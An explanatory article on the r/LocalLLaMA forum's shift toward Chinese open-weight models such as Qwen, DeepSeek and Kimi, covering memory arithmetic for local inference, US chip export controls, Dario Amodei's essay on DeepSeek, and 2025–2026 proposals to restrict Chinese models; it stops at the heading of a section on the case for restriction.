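# r/LocalLLaMA on Chinese open-weight models, chip export controls and proposed bans

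## How Chinese models became the subreddit's favourites

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the website Reddit for people who run AI language models on their own computers. It opened in March 2023 and takes its name from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released shortly before. Membership has since passed 500,000, according to the news site TokenFeed. In 2023 and 2024 the open models that most developers built on came from Meta and from the French company Mistral. By 2026 most of the models that members recommended came from China: Qwen (made by Alibaba), DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting the Chinese models as well. Many members oppose these policies, partly because they use the models in question every day.

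### Weights, memory and speed

A language model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a prompt. The maker of a hosted model keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets users send in prompts, while the maker of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, usually without the training data. Local inference means running such a model on hardware the user controls. The program llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov created on 10 March 2023, did the most to make this practical. According to a history of local models on the site Bubbles, it allowed a model with 7 billion parameters to run on a MacBook without a graphics card.

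Memory sets the limit on what a member can run. As a rule of thumb:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, more than a consumer graphics card holds. Quantization stores each parameter at lower precision, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits the same model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte card, with room left for the text the model is working on. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, which would require twenty-one such cards.

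Speed depends on how many parameters the model uses to produce each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks and sends each token through only a few blocks; the parameters that a token passes through are the active parameters. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to AI Archive's *The Invasion of the Middle Kingdom*. At 4 bits the computer therefore reads about 16 gigabytes for each token, as it would for a dense model of 32 billion parameters, and a company with a rack of server chips can run Kimi K2 fast and cheaply. A home user gains less, because the next token may use any of the blocks and all 500 gigabytes have to stay in memory. Nearly all the leading Chinese labs have adopted mixture-of-experts, according to *Architectural Choices in China's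 Open-Source AI Ecosystem* by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for downloading open models.

### What members wanted before DeepSeek

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of what the forum's members want. The team collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics by similarity of wording, chose the 23 topics relevant to their questions, and drew the sample from the posts with the most comments. One researcher then coded the threads and discussed the codes with the rest of the team. The paper gives two sizes for the sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments, so its counts of themes give only rough proportions.

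Members repeatedly brought up control over the model. They complained that hosted providers had changed models without notice and broken their workflows. One member used a language model in therapy and needed to run it locally to protect patients' privacy. Others liked experimenting without paying for each use. One said that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Members also resented refusals, and many sought "uncensored" versions that others had retrained to refuse less.

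The subreddit's members disagreed about what counts as open. Purists reserved the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code. Pragmatists pointed out that nobody on the forum could afford to retrain a large model, and judged a release by what they could do with the weights. They didn't much mind why a company gave its weights away, as long as it kept doing so.

Hostility to regulation was already strong. Among the comments on open source, Lee and colleagues coded 85 passages about regulation, more than for any other sub-theme. Members suspected that "safety" rules would protect large companies, and some predicted that removing models from trusted sites would drive people to less secure downloads. Politics, defined as the role of democracy in AI development, came last of all the themes with 13 passages. In one, a member asked sarcastically when Xi Jinping would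 next face an election. The sampling favoured threads about openness and adoption, so it may have missed some geopolitical argument. Still, these motives were reasons to support any developer that published capable weights with few restrictions, Chinese or not, and in 2023 and 2024 that was often Meta.

The corpus ends ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the study explains members' motives but doesn't cover their later turn to Chinese models. The evidence for that later period is the forum's own threads and dated digests of them, such as AINews and AI Signal. Language models write the summaries in these digests and can misreport a thread. A thread's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and it keeps changing for days, so a digest records it at only one moment. Voters also select themselves. Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 different commenters in almost two years, and the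 median commenter in their sample wrote a single comment. A high score shows that a post pleased the people who happened to vote on it, but does not measure the opinion of the forum's half a million members.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models by Hugging Face downloads and number of derivatives, which are versions that other developers have trained further or adapted. Mistral led at first, with 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Meta's share peaked at 44% in August. The software company Red Hat (2026) also describes Llama as dominant until early 2025, and says Qwen and DeepSeek were not yet popular before then.

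Llama's weak point was its licence, which limits commercial use. Some members in the study by Lee and colleagues thought the limits too generous to affect an individual or even a typical business. Not everyone agreed. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison republished (Willison (2025)), Nathan Lambert called the Llama and Gemma licences very restrictive beside their Chinese counterparts, and likely to make an IT department turn a model down. (Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models.)

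Lambert and Brand date the rise of Qwen to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. It came in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, so almost any computer could run some version. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026, when Meta's had fallen to 11%.

DeepSeek contributed highly capable models. In December 2024 its V3 model overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. R1 followed in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and at launch it rivalled the best hosted models. With 671 billion parameters, it was far too large for most members' machines. For them, DeepSeek offered smaller models based on Qwen and Llama and trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. By Lambert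 and Brand's count, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as R1 itself, which had 24.8 million.

Meta's next release coincided with its decline. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both came out in April 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many different hosted models, Meta's share of open-model traffic went from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. (The figures cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so a small remainder could have escaped the count.)

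In July 2025, Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the 11th, Alibaba began updating Qwen3 in several sizes on the 21st, and Z.ai published GLM-4.5 and the smaller GLM-4.5 Air on the 28th. Willison concluded at the end of the month that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs. Most of them also had permissive licences, which allow commercial use and modification with few conditions. Qwen3 used Apache 2.0 and the GLM models used MIT, but Kimi K2 used a modified MIT licence that does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Willison could run the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 Air on a well-equipped laptop.

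The models released in autumn 2025 improved mainly at agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. MiniMax M2 led the open models on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, according to the aggregator daily.dev. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November, could make several hundred tool calls in a row. But Understanding AI noted at the time that some Reddit commenters rated it below Qwen's coding models and GLM for agentic programming.

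In 2026 the flagship models became too large for home hardware. GLM-5.2, released in June under an MIT licence, ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. In July Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that set off the debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. Within days Alibaba announced Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters. The forum's thread on Qwen3.8, "Prepare your (v)ram", had the highest activity figure in that day's digest by AINews (2026), at 3,719. The replies expressed delight but also asked for a smaller model, and several members requested a 27-billion-parameter version. Alibaba did publish one, which reads text, images and video. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* describes it as built for coding and long agentic tasks.

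The table applies the rule of thumb above to some of these models. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs for the text it is processing.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 178 GB |
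| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | July 2025 (update) | 30 billion | 3 billion | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | 27 billion | all | 13.5 GB |

### How far the preference goes

Across Hugging Face as a whole, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. The gap kept widening after that. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 models built on Qwen, 2.6 times the number built on all of Meta's models, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day through July 2026.

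These figures are weaker evidence about r/LocalLLaMA than their size suggests. Automated systems download small models repeatedly, and a company that downloads a model once may serve it to thousands of people. Lambert and Brand also exclude repackaged GGUF files from their derivative counts, although many members use these files, which are in the format that llama.cpp reads. The same data look less one-sided when broken down by size. In May 2026, American models had the most lifetime downloads in four of seven size classes, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among models of 10 to 50 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b among those of 100 to 250 billion. Lifetime totals favour older models, especially Llama, but OpenAI released gpt-oss only in August 2025.

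Qwen seems to be the most popular model family on r/LocalLLaMA, with the others closer together in popularity. The *Top Local Models List* (2026), from the newsletter Latent Space, ranked the models that people on r/LocalLLaMA and similar subreddits were recommending in April 2026. Qwen 3.5 came first, followed by Google's Gemma 4, GLM, MiniMax, DeepSeek and gpt-oss-20b. For coding on one's own machine, the list reported an overwhelming consensus for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In April, the digest AI Signal (2026) listed many of the same model families, with Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 among the new entries in the subreddit's monthly thread on the best local models. According to the Italian site AI-RADAR, a member started a thread around March to thank Chinese developers, arguing that the community would be years behind without them, and many others agreed. The rankings rest on an editor's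 reading of what members wrote rather than a poll.

The most popular models on the forum are also much smaller than the ones that make the news. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), an unsigned count of posts from May, found that members talked most warmly about dense models of 27 billion parameters. In highly upvoted comments, members rated a dense model of that size above mixture-of-experts models several times larger, though Verum Research cautions that this is an impression, not a benchmark result. The main complaint was that a 16-gigabyte card cannot run such a model well. At 4 bits, the model leaves 2.5 gigabytes free on that card, which long documents or code soon fill. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Gerganov wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small tasks.

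Members who try to run a flagship model at home have to accept heavy compression or low speed, and usually both. When the company Unsloth shrank GLM-5.2 from 1.51 terabytes to 238 gigabytes, the compressed version picked the same next token as an 8-bit version about 82% of the time. Commenters in the thread that AINews summarised on 19 June objected that the 8-bit version was a poor basis for comparison because llama.cpp did not yet run GLM-5.2 correctly. According to the AINews digest of 22 June, another member built a machine with four 24-gigabyte graphics cards and 192 gigabytes of ordinary memory for about $6,000. It ran GLM-5.2 at about 7 tokens a second and Qwen3.6-27B at about 50.

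The same digest covers a thread on whether local inference makes financial sense. It began with an estimate that $20,000 of hardware would take five and a half years to pay for itself against the price of hosted GLM-5.2. Members disputed the numbers, but many conceded the general point and defended local inference for its privacy, control, uninterrupted access and the pleasure of tinkering. Lee and colleagues had found much the same reasons before R1. 0dev reports that some members of one thread use Chinese models through OpenRouter alongside their local ones, which gets them the low price but gives up part of the control and privacy that drew people to the forum.

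Other members prefer different models. One found Gemma 4 31B better than Qwen at following how the parts of a program depend on each other, according to PulseAugur. *r/localLlama + r/localLLM + r/sillytavernAI preferred models list* (swyxio, 2026) includes large models derived from Mistral's among its April 2026 favourites for role-play and fiction. A member who tried GLM-5.2 on a software design task reported outdated components and a serious slowdown, and got a better result from MiniMax. Some members would rather not argue about countries, and a popular post of September 2026 asked newcomers to keep political outrage out of technical threads, according to 0dev's *Community Reflection on r/LocalLLaMA's Shift from Niche Subreddit to Mainstream AI Hub*.

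## Chip export controls and Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained its models on chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China, mainly to slow the development of AI that the Chinese military could use. When DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025, many people concluded that the limits had failed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay on 29 January that the limits mattered more than before.

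### How the controls changed

The October 2022 rules set limits on chip performance that ruled out the H100, then Nvidia's best chip for training language models. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept them within the limits. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that former officials had told him the Biden administration knew by December 2022 that these sales would defeat the policy. The administration did not change the thresholds to block both chips until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from the two chips.

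Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is less efficient for training a model but more efficient for running one. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls the most comprehensive US attempt so far to control access to computing power worldwide, from chips to cloud services. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, withdrew the framework in May, and reversed its H20 decision in July. By January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Amodei called this "crazy" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

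### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by explaining that AI models' performance improves fairly smoothly as developers spend more on training. For illustration, he supposes that a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

The cost of reaching any given level also falls as researchers find better methods and chipmakers produce better chips. An innovation that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68 times a year. For 2025 he guesses "maybe ~4x/year", including hardware and other efficiencies. He argues that companies put the savings into better models and spend at least as much as before, so greater efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips.

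Until 2023, developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024, several added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Developers were still spending little on this stage, so an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Amodei concluded that several companies could, for the moment, build good reasoning models, but that this would soon end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars.

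Amodei applied all this to DeepSeek. He considered V3, the pretrained model of December 2024, the real achievement and praised its engineering, especially its use of mixture-of-experts and its handling of the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results about the text it has already read. He found R1 much less interesting. It added reinforcement learning to V3 and roughly reproduced what OpenAI had done with its o1 model.

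The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei could not confirm the number, but he valued such a stock at around $1 billion and guessed that it was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. The H800s had probably arrived before they were banned and the H20s were legal, but any H100s must have been smuggled. Amodei took the mix as evidence that the controls worked, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. Allen's account of the H800 suggests that the controls worked less well than that, and that DeepSeek benefited from a gap officials had known about for most of a year.

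Amodei expected AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them as well, the world would be "bipolar", and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and eventually take the lead. If China did not, the world would be "unipolar", and only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. They might then use the models to build better ones and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

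Amodei considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He did not expect China's own chips to compete with American ones soon. He said the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

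### Whether DeepSeek-V3 was cheaper than expected

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Amodei compared this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, which had cost "a few $10M's". He described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, the expected saving after a given number of months is:

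saving = 4^(months ÷ 12)

This gives a factor of 2.2 for 7 months and 3.2 for 10. Amodei used "3-4x", which corresponds to a gap of nine and a half months to a year. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was the weaker model, and concluded that a cost eight times lower would have been normal. The last column of the table shows what Sonnet must have cost for V3 to lie exactly on his trend.

| Gap between the models | Expected saving | With the factor of two | Sonnet's cost if V3 was on trend |
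|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 4.5 times | $25 million |
| 10 months | 3.2 times | 6.3 times | $36 million |
| 12 months | 4 times | 8 times | $45 million |

"A few $10M's" fits these figures, so Amodei had good reason to call V3 an expected point on the curve. He also wrote that V3 was probably somewhat behind the trend. That is true only if Sonnet cost less than the amounts in the last column, and he declined to give the exact cost. The comparison also depends on his guess of a fourfold rate. At the older rate of 1.68, which leaves out better hardware, V3 would have been on trend only if Sonnet cost about $15 million to $17 million.

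The factor of two is disputable. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second was better at programming. Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* (2025), by an engineer who writes as m-ric, argued that Amodei dated his comparison by the first version but judged quality by the second. If V3 was about as good as the first version, the factor of two no longer applies, and V3 was on trend only if Sonnet cost between $13 million and $18 million; if Sonnet cost several tens of millions, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. Comparing V3 with the second version keeps the factor of two but shortens the gap in time, which also lowers the expected saving.

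Members of r/LocalLLaMA had checked the $5.6 million figure in a thread summarised in the AINews (2025) issue of 28 January. One compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3, using known H100 rental prices and the number of active parameters, and found the figure plausible for a single training run, excluding salaries and failed attempts. Amodei also distinguished the cost of one model from the cost of the research behind it. Posts on X collected in AINews' *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025) put DeepSeek's spending on servers at $1.3 billion and its operating costs at $715 million.

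### Objections to the controls

The AINews issues covering 28 to 31 January list no r/LocalLLaMA thread about Amodei's essay, so they don't show how members received it. They do list threads from the same week on DeepSeek's costs, Huawei's chips and OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek, where members raised some of the same issues as Amodei's critics did elsewhere.

One objection is that American AI companies want protection from competitors. OpenAI had just accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and members in a thread summarised by AINews (2025) on 29 January called this a tactic to stifle competition by playing up a "China threat". Other critics made a similar charge against Amodei. M-ric pointed out that Anthropic had a reason to play down R1 because it did not yet sell a reasoning model. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from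 Chinese engineers and investors, one of whom told Amodei that "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Self-interest is a good reason to distrust a cost figure that only Anthropic can verify. It matters less for the argument about chips, which relies mostly on other people's figures. Nvidia has the opposite commercial interest, since the controls reduce its sales.

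Some critics thought Amodei undervalued DeepSeek's work. Members of the subreddit admired DeepSeek for programming Nvidia's chips in PTX, a low-level language that few American engineers use because Nvidia's more convenient CUDA has long met their needs. A thread in AINews' *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025) was about how DeepSeek could be so cheap. Members credited mixture-of-experts, 8-bit arithmetic and predicting several tokens at once, though some suspected government subsidies or deliberate losses. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the complaint that Amodei ignored R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero more important than R1.

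Yet the engineer who wrote the most detailed Chinese rebuttal, whom Geopolitechs does not name, accepts much of Amodei's description. The engineer wrote that DeepSeek had pushed existing techniques to their limits without inventing a new kind of model, and that any well-funded and capable team could have done the same in 2024 or 2025. For people who run models at home, Amodei's most important omission is that DeepSeek publishes its weights, which Willison (2025) pointed out. Chip controls can't stop anyone from using a model that is already on their computer, although a company that wants to serve it to millions of people still needs many chips.

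Another objection is that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress for this reason. In a thread about Donald Trump's praise for DeepSeek, members of r/LocalLLaMA took the company's success as proof that a leading model doesn't require a billion-dollar budget. Amodei's essay replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, and that American companies would apply its methods to larger stocks of chips. The second point is stronger, because DeepSeek publishes its methods. The first depends on the unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips and considers only the number of chips, not their type. H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s, which gave DeepSeek a particular reason to reduce communication between chips.

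The controls may also encourage China to build its own chips. A thread on the subreddit reported that DeepSeek had trained on H800s but was running R1 on the 910C, a chip made by the Chinese company Huawei. The thread had a score of 291 and 85 comments when AINews recorded it. The post's details were less impressive than its title, since the models it listed as available on Huawei's cloud service were small distilled ones. Several members doubted the report or described the 910C as slow and poorly supported by software. One expected more competition from the next generation, and another thought it was significant that China could run such models on its own chips at all. A third pointed out that Chinese companies such as Cambricon and Moore Threads had made graphics processors for years without much effect on the market.

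The Chinese engineer argued more broadly that controls would make the best chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs, but that Chinese companies would find other hardware and suppliers in the long run. Amodei could accept most of this, because he wanted a delay, though the two disagree about what a delay would achieve. Amodei thought that a country with a temporary lead might use its AI to build better AI and stay ahead, while the engineer expected knowledge to spread too fast for that. A LessWrong commenter raised the possibility that China would steal the first models that could build better AI. An answer in the same discussion was that China would probably lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

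### Graphics cards and prices

Chip policy also affects what members pay for their own hardware. Their busiest thread on the subject that week was about Trump's proposed tariffs of 25% to 100% on chips made in Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC produces most of the world's advanced chips. The thread scored 1,561 and drew 607 comments, compared with 291 and 85 for the one on Huawei. Many commenters expected consumers to pay more, and said that the US had neither the factories nor the expertise to replace TSMC. Some preferred subsidies for domestic production, like those in the CHIPS Act that Joe Biden had signed. Others thought the tariffs were a bargaining tactic, or warned that they would help China's chip industry.

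Members were suspicious of Nvidia as well. A post in AINews' *Mistral Small 3 24B and Tulu 3 405B* (2025) claimed that Nvidia had halved the speed at which its gaming cards could train models in 8-bit arithmetic. The documented figure for the RTX 4090 had dropped from 660.6 to 330.3 trillion operations a second. Many commenters thought this was probably a correction or a typo in the documentation, and some proposed testing old and new drivers. Others accused Nvidia of limiting the performance of cheap cards to protect sales of expensive ones. They also described how hard it was to do machine learning on other companies' hardware, which limits the appeal of any rival card, Chinese or not.

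### Evidence from 2026

Chinese models have stayed closer to the American ones than a forecast of a unipolar world would suggest. Kimi K3 approached the best US models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In December, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) to estimate that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This weakens Amodei's prediction that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only briefly. The gap is also shorter than the 7 to 10 months he had given for V3, although the two estimates use different methods. Raschka's estimate excludes any stronger models that American companies have not released, and distillation may partly explain the narrow gap.

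Amodei's expectations about hardware have held up better. He expected the difference in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries, but the difference is far greater than the factor of two or three that Amodei had estimated between DeepSeek and its US rivals. If Chinese companies have come within months of the leading models despite such a disadvantage, chips may matter less for catching up than Amodei thought. Chips could still determine who can run advanced models for millions of users, or who reaches the next stage first.

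DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This supports the member who had expected more from the generation after the 910C, and it weakens Amodei's claim that Chinese chips would not compete any time soon. It does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training, or that Huawei can make enough of them. It also does not show whether the controls caused Huawei's progress, since China had its own chipmakers before 2022.

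The most direct evidence of smuggling comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first such acknowledgement. Senators questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written evidence, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to any customer that was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia has built a system called Fleet Intelligence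 to help detect smuggling, but he thought no company could stop the trade alone.

The testimony undermines Amodei's statement that the government was closing the loopholes. His larger claim was that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but not millions, and testing it would require a count of smuggled chips. The number of diverted chips was one of the senators' main questions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Even a good count would miss any restricted chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, as lawmakers suspect they do.

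Legal sales also complicate the test, because Amodei's unipolar outcome assumed strict controls and the US government has chosen to permit H200 exports. In July 2026 he was still urging the US to keep powerful chips from China, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic gives thoughts on open-weights models, especially those from China*. By then the debate in Washington had shifted to the models themselves, and Amodei said he had never advocated banning open weights.

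## Proposals to restrict the models themselves

On 29 January 2025, the day Amodei published his essay, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill that could have made it a crime to download a Chinese model. Officials and members of Congress have since proposed milder measures, most of them aimed at companies and government agencies. By late November 2026, none of these proposals had stopped Americans from running Chinese models at home.

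### Hawley's bill and the measures of 2025

Senator Josh Hawley's bill would ban AI technology imports from China, AI technology exports to China, joint research with Chinese companies, and American investment in Chinese AI, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). Hawley argued that any money or data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. Under the import ban, anyone who knowingly downloaded DeepSeek could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*.

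Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, pointed out that the bill applied to far more than language models, because its definition of AI takes in almost any software that uses computation to determine an outcome. PyTorch and vLLM, which are widely used to build and run models, contain code by Chinese engineers, so American companies would struggle to prove that they were importing nothing Chinese. An American who published code could also break the export ban if someone at a Chinese university downloaded it. Gupta and Reddie doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the bill, and thought Congress was unlikely to pass it without major changes.

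In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China suggested a narrower restriction, which would bar federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models. It concluded that DeepSeek had trained its models on data from ChatGPT (Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*).

The Trump administration privately considered four other measures that year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have allowed US companies to host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.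 Commerce also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the White House

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. In blind tests of front-end coding, K3 beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, took this as a reason to regulate American companies less. On 19 July he wrote that the two leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

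The next day Axios reported that the administration was "showing signs" it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its sources described measures less direct than a ban. One spoke of purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that used the models. Another described a campaign to highlight possible backdoors, combined with support for American open models. According to AINews, the reaction on X was overwhelmingly hostile, and the critics included Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and the investor Bill Gurley.

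Later that week the White House defended open models and accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, but said Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* suggested that this distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without broadly limiting open weights.

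*The New York Times* reported that officials had privately debated tougher steps, including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and Jensen Huang used his first post on X, on 24 July, to defend open models. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive.

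Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and several American hosting companies offered the model the same day. The model's licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement, according to AINews' *a quiet day* (2026). At about the same time, Anthropic said that it had never sought a ban on open weights, and that it supported chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Some readers found this reasonable, while others noted that compulsory tests could still slow the release of the best open models.

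The White House partly settled the matter in August with a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for government review before release. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same, so a policy that exempts the best open models also exempts most of the best Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, said officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

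### Narrower measures since October

On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop the federal government from using or buying Chinese models. The ban would also cover software built on them, so an American company could lose federal customers for using a Chinese model in its product. The Senate's draft defence bill contains a similar rule for the Department of Defense. The rule names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, and covers models derived from theirs by further training, distillation, merging or quantization. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted in mid-October that neither proposal was law and that Commerce had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

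In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two days after that report, the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

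### The case for restriction

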